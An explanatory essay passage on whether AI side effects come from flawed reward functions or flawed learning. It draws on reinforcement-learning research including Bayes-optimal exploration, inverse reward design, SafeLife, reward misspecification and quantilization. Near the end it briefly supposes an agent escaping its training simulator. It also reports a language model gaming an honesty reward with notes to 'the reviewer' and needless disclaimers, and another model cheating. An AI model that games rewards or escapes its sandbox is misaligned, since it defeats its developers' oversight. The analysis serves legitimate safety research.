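Lindner and colleagues do not specify what their oracle knows about its environment. This hardly mattered in the room with the vase, where there was nothing to find out. An oracle that knows how its surroundings respond to every action never needs to explore, so any harm from exploring must come from the learning algorithm. But if the oracle is uncertain about its surroundings, its best option may be to take a risk, and some of the harm from exploring is then part of optimal behaviour.

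### One button, two oracles

Suppose a robot faces a button. Nine in ten such buttons open a door, which is worth 10, and the rest break a machine and leave the door shut. The robot can't tell which kind it faces, but it can always take a safe option worth 5, such as calling someone with a key. The designer's reward function subtracts 20 for a broken machine.

Pressing is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 9 − 2 = 7 on average, so a robot that reasons perfectly presses every time and breaks about 10 machines in 100 attempts. The owner should accept this if a machine really costs 20. But if it really costs 60, pressing is worth 9 − 6 = 3, and the robot should have taken the safe option. In that case the mistake is in the reward function, because the robot's reasoning was correct.

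An oracle that knows which button it faces presses the good ones and takes the safe option otherwise. It averages 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 5 = 9.5 and never breaks a machine. The table compares this *informed* oracle with an *uncertain* one, which knows only that nine buttons in ten are good.

| Charge for a broken machine | Informed oracle: machines broken per 100 buttons | Informed oracle: average return | Uncertain oracle: machines broken per 100 buttons | Uncertain oracle: average return |
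| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 9.5 | 10 | 9 |
| 20 | 0 | 9.5 | 10 | 7 |
| 60 | 0 | 9.5 | 0 | 5 |

At a penalty of 20, the broken machines are tied to the reward function if the oracle is uncertain but not if it is informed. In the top row, the reward function leaves the machine out, but the informed oracle still doesn't break it, because the bad button also fails to open the door. Judged against that oracle, the designer's omission doesn't matter, and every machine a real robot breaks is attributed to its learning algorithm.

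If a machine really costs 20, the test with the uncertain oracle ties the breakages to a correct reward function. To find out whether the reward function is at fault, the designer would also have to ask what the same oracle would do at the true cost.

The two oracles differ only over facts that are fixed but unknown to the agent. If every button had a 10% chance of breaking the machine each time it was pressed, even the informed oracle would know only the odds. It would press at a charge of 20, as the uncertain oracle would.

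### Optimal behaviour under uncertainty

The standard term for the uncertain oracle's behaviour is *Bayes-optimal*. The agent starts with a *prior*, a probability for each way its environment might work, and revises these probabilities by Bayes' rule as it observes what happens. The revised probabilities are its *belief*. A Bayes-optimal policy has the highest expected return, averaged over the environments the prior allows and including the rewards the agent earns while it is still learning which environment it is in.

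This can be written as an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with a larger state. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls the combination of the physical state s and the belief b a *hyperstate*. The reward for action a is its expected value under the belief:

R⁺(s, b, a) = E[R(s, a)], averaging over the reward functions that b allows

An action now changes both the world and the agent's belief. In the button example, the belief is the probability that the button is good. It starts at 0.9, rises to 1 if the door opens, and falls to 0 if the machine breaks. The agent can therefore calculate the value of information. As *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains, the best policy chooses actions both for their immediate reward and for what they reveal, which can help the agent earn more reward later.

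For example, suppose the robot will come back to the same button, so that it makes n visits in all. A broken machine stays broken, the robot pays for it once, and the safe option remains available. If the robot presses on its first visit, it knows the answer from then on, and its expected total is

0.9 × 10n + 0.1 × (5(n − 1) − c) = 9.5n − 0.5 − 0.1c

where c is the charge for the machine. Taking the safe option every time gives 5n. With one visit, pressing is better if c is below 40. With two visits, the limit rises to 85. At a charge of 60, then, the uncertain oracle leaves the button alone if it will pass only once, but tries it if it will pass twice. That first press is exploration, and it breaks the machine one time in ten, under a reward function that may be exactly right.

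Exploring can also prevent harm. In the single-visit case, suppose the robot can first inspect the wiring to learn which button it faces, which lowers its reward by 1. At a charge of 20, inspecting is worth 9.5 − 1 = 8.5, more than pressing blindly (7) or taking the safe option (5). If the reward function leaves out the machine, pressing blindly is worth 9, so the robot doesn't inspect. It inspects only if the charge exceeds 5. How carefully a perfect reasoner explores therefore depends on the reward function, which makes it hard to treat all exploration as a matter for the learning algorithm.

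*VariBAD* (Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues, 2019) compared several ways of exploring a small gridworld. The agent had six episodes of 15 steps each to find a goal hidden in a marked area. A policy given the goal's location set the upper limit on performance. The Bayes-optimal policy searched the possible squares systematically and matched that limit from the second episode. Posterior sampling, a common shortcut, guesses one location, walks straight there and then guesses again. It revisited squares and needed all six episodes.

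Planning over beliefs is intractable for all but the smallest problems. Zintgraf and colleagues therefore trained a neural network on many versions of the task to approximate the Bayes-optimal policy. The network matched the informed policy from the third episode onward. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts the network's shortfall in the gridworld at no more than 14%, but notes that nobody has shown it to be Bayes-optimal on more sophisticated sets of tasks. The uncertain oracle is even harder to compute than the informed one because it involves a larger planning problem.

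The informed oracle is a special case of the uncertain one. On average, a Bayes-optimal policy can't outperform one chosen with knowledge of the environment, and according to *Better Optimism By Bayes* (2014), the two do equally well if, for instance, the prior allows only the true environment. Choosing between the oracles therefore means choosing a prior, but the 2021 definition supplies only a reward function.

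A bad prior can cause harm by itself. Suppose only half of the buttons are good, but the robot's prior still says nine in ten. At a charge of 20, the robot expects 7 from pressing but on average gets 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 20 = −5. *Robust Bayesian reinforcement learning through tight lower bounds* (2011) points out that a Bayes-optimal policy is optimal only on the assumption that the environment was drawn from the agent's belief, so it need not be optimal for the true environment. Here neither the charge for the machine nor the robot's reasoning is wrong, so the oracle's test does not clearly attribute the damage to either the reward function or the learning algorithm.

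Lindner and colleagues probably had the informed oracle in mind, since their exclusion of safe exploration is clearest if an optimal policy has nothing to explore. But they also call the ability to predict consequences fundamental to minimizing side effects, and discuss agents that differ in this ability. Their example is an agent with a powerful physics engine in an environment as chaotic as the weather. It can foresee that almost any movement will change the details of the future, so an impact penalty may push it towards doing nothing. The same penalty formula can therefore work differently depending on what the agent knows.

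### Learning everything means risking everything

Training an agent that is guaranteed to become as good as the informed oracle in any environment might avoid this choice. However, *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that, under an assumption about the true environment, an agent with this guarantee will be destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1.

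They call an agent *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, with probability 1, the return it can expect from now on approaches the best that any policy could expect from the same position. This must hold in every computable environment, meaning one whose probabilities a computer program could calculate as precisely as we like. The environment never resets, and an agent stuck in a trap still meets the standard if no policy could do better from inside the trap. Plaut and colleagues object to this type of guarantee because it allows catastrophic errors as long as the agent does as well as possible afterwards.

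By the theorem, for any event, with probability 1, either the event eventually happens, whether or not such an agent causes it, or the agent loses access to it. An event stays accessible if the agent keeps meeting some recognizable situation in which a fixed plan of fixed length would cause the event with at least some fixed probability ε. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up destroyed or, in the paper's term, incapacitated. Cohen and colleagues chose that word because an advanced agent that can no longer destroy itself has probably lost many other abilities too. By the same theorem, a vase must eventually break or end up permanently out of the agent's reach.

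The proof assumes "No Heaven", meaning that no course of action in the true environment leads to nearly maximal reward forever. Suppose the agent has tried some plan 50 times and never tries it again. Another computable environment behaves identically up to that point but gives maximal reward forever after the 51st attempt. The agent can't tell the two environments apart from its experience, and its guarantee covers both, so it must try the plan again. The same argument applies after any number of attempts, so the agent tries every plan infinitely often in every situation that keeps recurring.

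If one of those plans breaks the vase with probability at least ε each time it is tried, the vase survives n attempts with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. At ε = 0.01, this bound is about 37% after 100 attempts and about 4 in 100,000 after 1,000. Cohen and colleagues prove a similar result for agents whose shortfall only has to shrink to zero on average. They add that the known asymptotically optimal agents explore enough for the same result to hold even without the No Heaven assumption.

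A Bayes-optimal agent can escape because it doesn't have the guarantee. In a simplified example from the paper, one action always pays 0.5. The other either never pays, with prior probability one half, or pays nothing until some unknown step and 1 from then on. Future rewards are discounted by 0.9 per step, and values are scaled so that a constant reward of 0.5 is worth 0.5. Trying the unknown action at the start and returning to the safe one if it fails is worth 0.5875, so the agent should explore. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that it will never pay is 102/103, and another attempt is worth at most about 0.455. The agent therefore stops exploring and won't find out if the action starts paying at step 150.

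Cohen and colleagues think it is reasonable to give up like this. As a child, one of them wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested the idea, but it bothered him that he might be missing out. Their proposal leaves exploration to a mentor.

The theorem covers infinite time and gives no date for the disaster. It also requires an agent that can't exclude any computable environment in advance, whereas the designer of a household robot can tell it that hitting a vase for the 51st time brings no reward. The theorem is still a good reason not to use the informed oracle to assign blame. If a learner must come to match that oracle in every environment, the test attributes to its learning algorithm some harm that no algorithm with the same guarantee could avoid.

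### Whose purposes the exploration serves

In most deep reinforcement learning, exploration has two sources. A policy may explore during an episode because this raises its return, as the robot did when it inspected the wiring. Programmers also add a rule that makes the agent try actions to help later training, such as occasionally taking a random action. Random actions tend to lower the return of the episode in which they happen, and researchers on safe exploration mostly try to make these actions less harmful.

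This suggests a workable compromise in which we attribute harm from random trials to the learning algorithm and harm from looking around to the policy. The vases that the earlier robot broke by picking routes at random are an example of the first kind. For the second kind, we can ask whether an uncertain oracle with the same prior would have taken the same risk. The compromise works less well for a robot that learns continuously, because a single policy may have to balance risk now against later learning.

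Exploration also raises a different problem if training has given the agent a goal that it plans towards and that may differ from what the reward function specifies. The agent then values information that helps it achieve its own goal. If the agent in CoinRun had learned the goal of reaching the right-hand end of the level, it would explore to find faster ways there. It would have no reason to visit the coin to check whether that was the intended goal, so exploration would make it more capable without correcting the misgeneralization.

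An agent would have a reason to check only if it were uncertain about the goal. Hyperstates can in principle represent this uncertainty, since a belief can cover reward functions as well as environments, but someone still has to supply a sensible prior over goals. The oracle in the 2021 definition has no such uncertainty, because the designer gives it the reward function.

### Which environment the oracle optimizes in

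Even if we assume that an oracle knows everything about its environment, we still have to specify which environment that is. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who builds a robot to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass where possible. She designs the reward function for places with grass and dirt paths. The robot later encounters lava, which she never considered, and drives straight through it because the reward function has no penalty for lava.

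An optimal policy for Alice's reward function does exactly what she wants in the places she had in mind, but it destroys the robot in the place with the lava. Whether the harm is tied to the reward function therefore depends on which environment the oracle optimizes for. For damage that has already happened, the natural choice is the environment where it happened. Alice's reward function then fails the test, while the reward in CoinRun passes. A designer who wants to test a reward function in advance can't choose this way, because she doesn't know where the robot will end up. She could average over possible environments, but she would need a prior over them, and if she has never thought of lava, her prior won't include it.

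*Inverse reward design* lets the robot make use of this ignorance. The robot treats the written reward function, called the *proxy*, as evidence about what Alice wants. It assumes that she was likely to choose a proxy if that proxy led to good behaviour, by her true standards, in the training environment:

P(proxy | true reward) ∝ exp(β × expected true return of the behaviour that the proxy produces in training)

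A larger β means a more competent designer. The robot uses Bayes' rule to infer the true reward from the proxy. Because the training environment has no lava, a reward function with a large penalty for lava leads to the same behaviour there as one with no penalty. The proxy therefore leaves the robot as uncertain about lava as it was before.

This uncertainty helps only if the robot is cautious, because maximizing the expected return is the same as using the average reward function. In the button example, if the robot thinks the penalty for a broken machine is equally likely to be 20 or 60, the average is 40, and pressing the button is exactly as good as the safe option. If the average were slightly lower, the robot would press it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead sample several possible reward functions and choose the path that does best in the worst case. Suppose lava lies on the 4-step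 route from the earlier room, and the possible penalties are 0, 1 and 5. In the worst case, the short route is worth 1 and the long route is worth 4, so the robot takes the long route.

The researchers tested inverse reward design in gridworlds called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. Lava appeared only in the test maps, where it covered 5% of the squares. When the robot could recognize each type of terrain, inverse reward design kept it off the lava, while a robot that took the proxy reward literally often drove through. In a harder version, the robot got only 50 numbers describing each square. The researchers made the proxy by fitting a reward predictor to 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target squares, so its value for lava was arbitrary. Inverse reward design still helped. Both robots did worse when the proxy relied on a classifier that had to label every square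 as dirt, grass or target. The literal robot did worse because the classifier could easily mistake at least one lava square for the target. The inference was harder for inverse reward design because it had to explain behaviour planned on the classifier's labels using only weighted sums of the 50 numbers, and the labels are not a weighted sum of those numbers.

This harder version also blurs the distinction, because the reward function was itself learned by an algorithm. It failed on lava because its training examples contained none. By the oracle's test, the harm is tied to the reward function, since an optimal policy would still head into any lava that the reward function scored highly. But the harm came from a learned model that generalized badly, and better training examples might have prevented it.

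The method also needs a prior that includes something close to the true reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues considered only reward functions that are weighted sums of the features the robot observes, and they warn that a poor choice of features could exclude the true reward. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) keeps the assumption that the designer implicitly knows the true reward and picks a proxy that works approximately in training. With worst-case planning, a robot avoids anything missing from its training environment, which keeps it away from lava but would also keep it away from a giant pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect the robot will need to go back to the designer and ask.

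## Whether diagnosis and remedies follow the same line

Classifying a side effect only partly tells a designer what to change. In principle, she should rewrite the reward if the harm is tied to the reward function, and train the agent differently if it comes from the learning algorithm. But she cannot always tell the two apart in a system too large for anyone to compute an optimal policy, and the remedies do not always work mainly on their own kind of harm.

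### Diagnosis without an oracle

In a gridworld, the designer can use value iteration to compute an optimal policy and see whether it breaks the vase, but in a larger system she can only compare policies that somebody has already found.

Suppose there is no penalty for breaking the vase, and a badly trained robot breaks it on an 8-step crossing, for a return of 2. The designer steers the robot around the vase by hand and gets 4. The harmless policy earned more, so the robot's own policy was not optimal. But the reward function is still faulty, because the 4-step route through the vase, which the robot never found, returns 6. The designer's trial showed only that S, the best return without the harm, is at least 4. To rule out a fault in the reward function, she would have to show that H, the best return with the harm, is lower than S, and H depends on every harmful policy, including those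 nobody has tried. Similarly, a harmful policy that beats every harmless one found so far suggests that the reward function makes the harm optimal, but a better harmless policy may exist.

Sometimes the task has a known maximum return. If the robot earned 10 for crossing the room and lost nothing for taking extra steps, no policy could earn more than 10. A robot that earned 10 without touching the vase would prove that maximizing the reward doesn't require breaking it, though a policy that breaks the vase might also earn 10.

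Knowing the maximum also allows a more precise test. Suppose the environment is deterministic and the reward excludes the harm by a margin m = S − H. A policy that does the harm in a fraction p of its episodes earns at most H in those and at most S in the others, so its average return is at most S − pm. This gives

p ≤ (shortfall from the optimal return) / m

With a penalty of 5, the exploring robot averaged 3.7 against an optimum of 4, a shortfall of 0.3. The margin was 3, so the robot could break the vase in at most 0.3 / 3 = 10% of episodes, which is exactly how often it did. Suppose another robot is known to be within 0.3 of the optimum but breaks the vase in 60% of its episodes. If the reward excludes the breakage, the margin is at most 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5, so the designer should look at the reward function first. She can calculate the shortfall only if she knows the optimal return or an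 upper limit on it, and she usually knows neither.

In practice, a researcher can train for longer, repeat the training with different random seeds, or use a larger network. All three provide some evidence about what an optimal policy would do, but none is conclusive.

Longer training usually raises the return, but the return can level off well short of the optimum, and harm can come and go during training. The tree-chopping agent studied by Shah and colleagues cut down almost everything before it learned to leave some trees standing, so someone who stopped the run in the middle could easily have blamed the reward function. If runs with different seeds reach the same return and only some of them cause the harm, the reward may permit it. Harm in every run is weaker evidence against the reward than it seems, because the runs share an algorithm and a set of training situations. This is why CoinRun's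 agents consistently ran to the right. A larger network may optimize better but also generalize differently.

Some side effects are easier to attribute to the reward function or the learner because they cost the agent reward. *Negative Side Effects and AI Agent Indicators*, by Burden, Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh, describes several properties of side effects using a drone that sprays crops. A *blocking* side effect stops the agent from doing its task, as when the drone damages itself and can't fly. Blocking effects are detectable because the agent can no longer earn the reward, and they suggest a fault in the learner because an optimal policy that could foresee them would avoid them. *Effect indifference* means that the harm doesn't affect the reward, as when the drone sprays something other than the crops. In a *reward trade-off*, the agent uses up shared resources because doing so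 helps it earn more reward. These last two correspond roughly to harm that the reward permits and harm that it forces, and neither can be detected from the agent's return.

*Expectation Alignment* (2024) defines a reward function as misspecified when the policy the agent identifies for it doesn't satisfy the user's expectations. The user may have had wrong beliefs about the agent, or may have been unable to work out what the reward would lead to. The designer can apply this definition to the policy she has, without an oracle. Read literally, though, it also counts a reward function as misspecified when the agent simply learned badly, so she can't use it to decide whether to fix the reward function or the learning algorithm.

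### What longer training did in SafeLife

Side effects should decline as agents improve if they come mainly from incompetence, and persist or grow if they come mainly from the reward function. Burden and colleagues looked for such a trend in SafeLife, the game in which Turner and colleagues had tested their penalty.

The agent has to build patterns on marked squares and then walk to an exit. Its reward again ignores the green cells. Burden and colleagues trained agents with PPO and DQN (a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network) for 5, 10 and 30 million steps. They tested each agent on 13,000 boards across 13 levels of difficulty.

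To score the damage, they simulated the board for 1,000 more steps after the agent had finished and compared the green cells with those on a board that never had an agent. A score of 0 means the agent disturbed nothing, and a score of 1 means it destroyed every green cell. In the paper's example, an agent that destroys four of the board's seven green cells scores 4/7. The score can exceed 1 if the agent makes green cells multiply.

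| Agent | Training steps | Boards passed | Share of possible reward | Side effect score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random actions | – | 9.7% | 0.181 | 0.688 |
| DQN | 5 million | 4.3% | 0.272 | 0.229 |
| DQN | 10 million | 9.8% | 0.417 | 0.268 |
| DQN | 30 million | 29.9% | 0.495 | 0.247 |
| PPO | 5 million | 68.2% | 0.658 | 0.324 |
| PPO | 10 million | 67.8% | 0.676 | 0.241 |
| PPO | 30 million | 70.9% | 0.695 | 0.243 |

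All the trained agents did much less damage than the random one, even though nothing in their reward protected the green cells. Side effects showed no clear trend with more training. DQN passed seven times as many boards after 30 million steps as after 5 million, but its side effects rose slightly. PPO's side effects fell between 5 and 10 million steps and then stayed level. The safest agent was DQN after 5 million steps, but it passed fewer boards than the random agent and covered only about 7% of the board, against 35% for the random agent, so it was probably safe because it did very little. The published figures show the spread across test boards but not across separate training runs, so I wouldn't put much weight on differences of a few hundredths.

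When episodes are sorted by reward, PPO's side effects increase up to about 40% of the maximum reward and then decrease. Burden and colleagues suggest that damage peaks where the agent only partly knows what to do. Episodes with the maximum reward had very few side effects, so earning it evidently didn't require much damage on those boards. This may not hold on harder boards, where the green cells are more likely to be in the way. It may also not hold if the objective discounts later rewards, since a quick route through the green cells could then be worth more than a slower one that avoids them.

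Hernández-Orallo also wrote *Negative side effects*, an encyclopaedia-style entry for the EU-funded research project TAILOR, with Martínez-Plumed and colleagues. They contrast a clumsy, incompetent agent, which may break everything around it, with a very proficient one, which may exhaust all the available resources and disrupt anyone who interferes with its goals. They consider it crucial for safer design to recognize these as different causes.

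This contrast fits the SafeLife results fairly well, but it isn't quite the distinction that Lindner and colleagues drew. How skilled an agent looks is also a poor guide to why it causes harm. For the clumsy agent, the entry cites work on incomplete knowledge by Saisubramanian and others, but the box-pushing robot in their related experiments wasn't clumsy. It dirtied the rug because it followed the best route for its task. The CoinRun agents were also proficient, but they failed under a correct reward function.

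### More capable agents and faulty rewards

In other experiments, the reward pushes towards the wrong behaviour, and more capability often makes things worse. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) used four simulations, covering traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. They defined a true objective for each simulation, then trained agents on a total of nine flawed substitutes across the four. Some substitutes gave the right considerations the wrong weights. Others measured the wrong quantity, or the right one in only part of the environment.

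In one traffic simulation, cars join a motorway from a slip road, and the agent controls some of them. The true objective included short commutes, but the agent's reward used average speed. Small networks learned to merge while slightly slowing the other cars. Larger networks stopped their cars on the slip road and never merged. This raised average speed because the cars already on the motorway greatly outnumbered those waiting, but it also raised average commute time because the stopped cars never completed their trips.

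Pan and colleagues varied the number of parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the simulation. The true reward dropped under five of the nine substitute rewards, and in four of those cases it dropped suddenly as behaviour changed, which they call a *phase transition*. It didn't drop under the other four substitutes. In Riverraid, for instance, one substitute favoured surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks flew better and passed more checkpoints, so their game scores rose too, although some agents found a bug that let them sit still at the start of the level.

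The motorway result is a real example of the latent side effects described earlier. The larger network earned a higher specified return by doing harm, so the smaller network's harmless merging was not optimal under the specified reward. The result doesn't prove that every optimal policy blocks the slip road, but a designer who saw it would be right to suspect the reward function.

Model size isn't the only kind of capability, and the other kinds are harder to interpret. When the traffic agent could control acceleration more finely, its specified reward stayed roughly constant while the true reward fell. Finer control makes more policies possible, which changes the problem the oracle has to solve, so this experiment doesn't simply move the learner closer to the same optimum. In Riverraid, longer training on a reward that underpenalized jerky movement first raised the true reward and then lowered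 it. The paper's summary of results lists no misalignment for what appears to be the same reward, so two reasonable tests of one reward function may disagree.

Checking the reward function against examples of behaviour wouldn't have helped much, because the specified and true rewards were positively correlated in most cases, even for trained agents that exploited the difference between them. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies by measuring how far their actions departed from those of a trusted policy. Each of the three detectors they report scored below 60% on at least one of five tasks, where guessing would score 50%. Such a detector also responds to any departure from the trusted policy, whatever caused it.

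A later study, *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023), removed the learner by using value iteration on small random environments, so nothing in its results comes from exploration or generalization. The study varied how strongly the policy pursued a flawed reward, from acting at random to acting optimally. In 19.3% of 30,400 cases, the true reward ended lower than it had been at some weaker level of optimization. This is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The percentage depends on how the study generated its environments and rewards, so it isn't an estimate for real systems. The result does show that harm can increase with optimization when only the reward function is at fault.

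*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a theoretical version for systems trained on human preferences, such as language models. It writes the reward for an answer as

r = αq + (1 − α)s

where q measures whether the answer is really acceptable, s is a spurious feature that happened to go along with approval in the data, and α is the weight on the real quality. Suppose α is 0.6. Answer A has q = 0.9 and s = 0, for a reward of 0.54. Answer B has q = 0.5 and s = 1, for a reward of 0.7. A model that gives each answer half the time is acceptable 70% of the time on average. If training makes B five times as likely as A, this falls to about 57%. The paper includes an example in which training lowers the true acceptance rate even though the reward looked predictive beforehand.

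Together, these results support a modest version of the distinction. If harm increases along with the specified return, the designer has good reason to inspect the reward function, but if it stays level or declines, as in SafeLife, either the reward function or the learning algorithm could be the cause.

### Methods that work on both kinds

Krakovna and colleagues wrote in 2020 that safe exploration methods only partly solve the problem of side effects, and that methods for side effects only partly solve safe exploration. Safe exploration methods help with side effects, they argued, because many of them change the agent's incentives and so can remove some incentives to do harm. For example, a method that penalizes risk may keep the robot from getting trapped or damaged, because those outcomes lower its reward. But it gives the robot no reason to spare a vase that its reward function ignores.

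Schimpf and Fluri, in a post written for the AI Safety Camp research programme, give a reason for the second half. Relative reachability, attainable utility and the future-task reward all depend on estimates that the agent must first learn. During this warm-up, the penalty can't be relied on to prevent side effects. If the warm-up takes place in a simulator, the estimates may not carry over to the real world. They offer no experiments to support this argument, but it fits the training schedule of Turner and colleagues, who left the penalty out while the agent learned its auxiliary values.

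Impact penalties also depend on how the learner describes the world. One proposal is to make this description coarse, so that the penalty ignores trivial changes. Lindner and colleagues reply that an advanced system may benefit from changing its own description to predict consequences better. The designer would then lose control over how detailed the description is, and therefore some control over what the penalty measures, even though the formula stays the same.

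Reversibility belongs to both families of methods. Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, used it to make exploration safer. Their agent learns two policies at once. The forward policy does the task, and the reset policy learns to put everything back. Before the agent takes an action a in state s, the algorithm checks whether

Q_reset(s, a) > Q_min

where Q_reset estimates how well the reset policy would do after that action. If resetting earns 1 for success and 0 for failure, this is simply the probability that the agent can undo what it is about to do. When the estimate is below the threshold, the action is cancelled and the reset policy takes over. A person has to step in only if several attempts to reset fail.

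Raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 in a small gridworld cut the number of manual resets by 78% without lengthening the training. In a simulated task where an arm pushes a puck, the method eventually matched the reward of ordinary training with half the resets. With a simulated cheetah running on a cliff, it needed about a tenth as many resets as ordinary training and ended with a higher reward. The agent still can't learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has visited that state or a similar one.

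Another of their gridworlds has two goals, one of which the agent can't leave once it arrives. The task reward doesn't favor either goal, so the forward policy can end up at the one it can't leave. The reset policy steered the agent away from that goal. This safe exploration method prevented a harm that better training on the task reward alone would give the agent no incentive to avoid.

Krakovna and colleagues used reversibility as an auxiliary reward, which the agent earns for remaining able to return to the starting state. They show that this is a special case of their future-task method with only one possible future task. The reward kept the agent from breaking the vase but failed in the box and coin worlds, where the task requires irreversible acts, such as collecting a coin. After such an act, the agent could no longer earn the auxiliary reward, so stranding boxes brought no further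 penalty. Eysenbach and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the agent can reset from at least one of the states with the highest reward.

In the room with the vase and no penalty, the two uses of reversibility can produce the same behaviour. A robot with a well-trained reset policy goes around the vase because it couldn't undo the damage, provided someone has defined a successful reset to include an intact vase. A robot with a large enough reversibility reward also goes around it. But the reset policy leaves the task reward unchanged, so an oracle given that reward would still take the short route, and the incentive to break the vase remains if someone later removes the check to speed the robot up. The reversibility reward changes what is optimal, so a better learner would also spare the vase.

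### Declining to optimize fully

Early stopping and quantilization take this further. Both reduce harm tied to the reward function without correcting the reward function at all.

Karwowski and colleagues derive a rule for when to stop optimizing the specified reward. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The expected return is then a weighted sum of these frequencies, so each reward function corresponds to a direction in which behaviour could change. The possible behaviours form a shape with flat faces. Optimization moves the policy in the direction of the specified reward until the policy reaches a face, and then moves it along that face. If the directions of the specified and true rewards are less than 90° apart, the movement before the first face increases both rewards. Moving along a face can then keep raising the specified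 reward while lowering the true one.

Suppose the designer is sure that the angle between the two rewards is at most θ. A step at an angle φ to the specified reward could be as much as φ + θ from the true one, so it is certain to help only while φ + θ is below 90°. This is the same as requiring that

cos φ > sin θ

The left side is the specified reward gained per unit of change in behaviour, as a fraction of the fastest possible rate. If θ is 30°, training should stop once that fraction falls below half.

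The rule prevented the drop in true reward in all of the paper's experiments, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of environment. The designer also needs a reliable upper limit on the error in her reward function. If this limit, θ, is too small, the worst case is as bad as it would be with no stopping rule. Measuring the changes in behaviour is difficult in large environments.

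Stopping early may also leave a real learner clumsy, a danger Karwowski and colleagues avoided by using value iteration. In SafeLife, PPO did more damage after 5 million steps than after 10 million, while DQN did slightly less, so whether stopping at 5 million would have helped depended on the algorithm.

Quantilization restrains the choice of action instead. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, presents it as Jessica Taylor's alternative to agents that maximize expected utility. Its example is an agent that is told to make money on the stock market and has no regard for whether it causes a crash. A *quantilizer* starts from a distribution of actions that people trust, ranks the actions by the specified objective, and picks at random from the top fraction q. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as in the trusted distribution. According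 to *when to use quantilization*, a post on the forum LessWrong, this is the best way to pursue the specified objective under that limit.

Suppose people crossing a room walk through the vase 1% of the time and around it otherwise, and the reward function doesn't include the vase. Crossings through the vase have a return of 6 and the others have a return of 4, so the harmful crossings rank highest. With q = 0.5, the quantilizer breaks the vase in 2% of crossings and has an average return of 4.04. With q = 0.1, it breaks the vase in 10% of crossings and averages 4.2. With q = 0.01, it breaks the vase every time, as the oracle would.

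*Embedded Agency* (2019) makes this objection in general terms. Adjusting the setting seems to improve performance while the risk grows, until the agent fails, possibly suddenly. It also raises the questions of where a trusted distribution would come from and how anyone would choose an acceptable level of risk. Krakovna and colleagues add that quantilization doesn't consistently remove the incentive for side effects, since the agent will still pick harmful actions some of the time. This is fair, but for a harm that people rarely cause, a rate of 2% is much better than the oracle's 100%.

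### Repairs that survive a better learner

Changing the reward function can also reduce harm caused by the learning algorithm. A robot with slightly wrong estimates may walk through the vase when the penalty is 2.1 but go around it when the penalty is 5, because the larger penalty leaves more room for error. The oracle would have gone around the vase under either penalty, so the learning algorithm caused the original harm, even though changing the reward function fixed it. The same change doesn't help if a robot breaks vases only because it sometimes picks its route at random.

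A successful repair therefore doesn't confirm the diagnosis. If the vase survives after the designer raises the penalty, breaking it may have been the best policy under the old reward, or it may have scored worse by too small a margin for this learner. If the vase survives after she stops training early, the reward function may still be wrong. Switching off random exploration is more informative, because any harm that disappears must have depended on the random trials. Harm that remains could come from the reward function or from a badly learned policy.

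The distinction is more useful for predicting how long a repair will last. A city that used the motorway system could avoid the blocked slip road by keeping the smaller network, without changing the reward. That might be a sensible choice for years, even if nobody worked out what an optimal policy does. But if an engineer later installed a larger network to improve traffic flow, the cars could stop merging again, because the reward would still favour average speed over getting everyone home.

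## Whether harm during training can be set aside in practice

The blocked motorway was simulated, so no real traffic was delayed while the networks were learning. Most experiments on side effects are also simulated. If mistakes in training never do any harm, Lindner and colleagues can safely leave them out, and a designer can focus entirely on the reward function. Such mistakes do little harm if the agent trains in a simulator, if people can undo its actions, or if it stops learning before its release.

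### When mistakes in training are cheap

A robot trained in simulation can break ten thousand vases without doing any real damage, and only its final policy is used in the real room. But the simulator has to be accurate about whatever might get damaged. If simulated vases never wobble when the robot brushes against them, it may learn to brush against them and then break a real vase after training has ended. Training on the real robot avoids this mismatch, but the robot can then do real damage while it learns.

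The simulator also has to be isolated from the outside world. An agent in a simulated room can't affect the real room, but a software agent trains on a computer connected to others. If the agent escapes the simulator in one episode in a million, a run of 10 million episodes will produce about 10 escapes. Training will make escapes more common if they help the agent earn reward.

Undoing a mistake works well when the damage is in the agent itself, because developers save copies of a model as it trains and can return to an earlier one. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company discarded three days of reinforcement learning on a language model called Mythos Preview in February 2026. The model had started writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and it added excessive disclaimers to earn a reward intended for honesty.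 Anthropic went back to a copy from before the model had learned these habits and changed the training tasks. Restoring that copy would not have undone effects outside the model if, for example, it had sent a message to a stranger. Developers also have to notice a problem before they can undo it, and Anthropic didn't detect an earlier model's tendency to cheat until late in its training.

Most systems stop learning before release, so users never encounter an agent that is trying things at random. But freezing a policy also preserves its mistakes. The CoinRun agents would have kept running past the coin, whereas the tree-chopping agent could recover because it never stopped learning. Freezing also does not help anyone the agent harmed before its release.

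Some products do keep learning from their users. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025) describes how the company Cursor trained the model that suggests a programmer's next edit in its code editor. The model handled more than 400 million requests a day. Cursor released a version, recorded which suggestions people accepted, trained on the results and released the next version. Releasing a version and collecting the data took one and a half to two hours.

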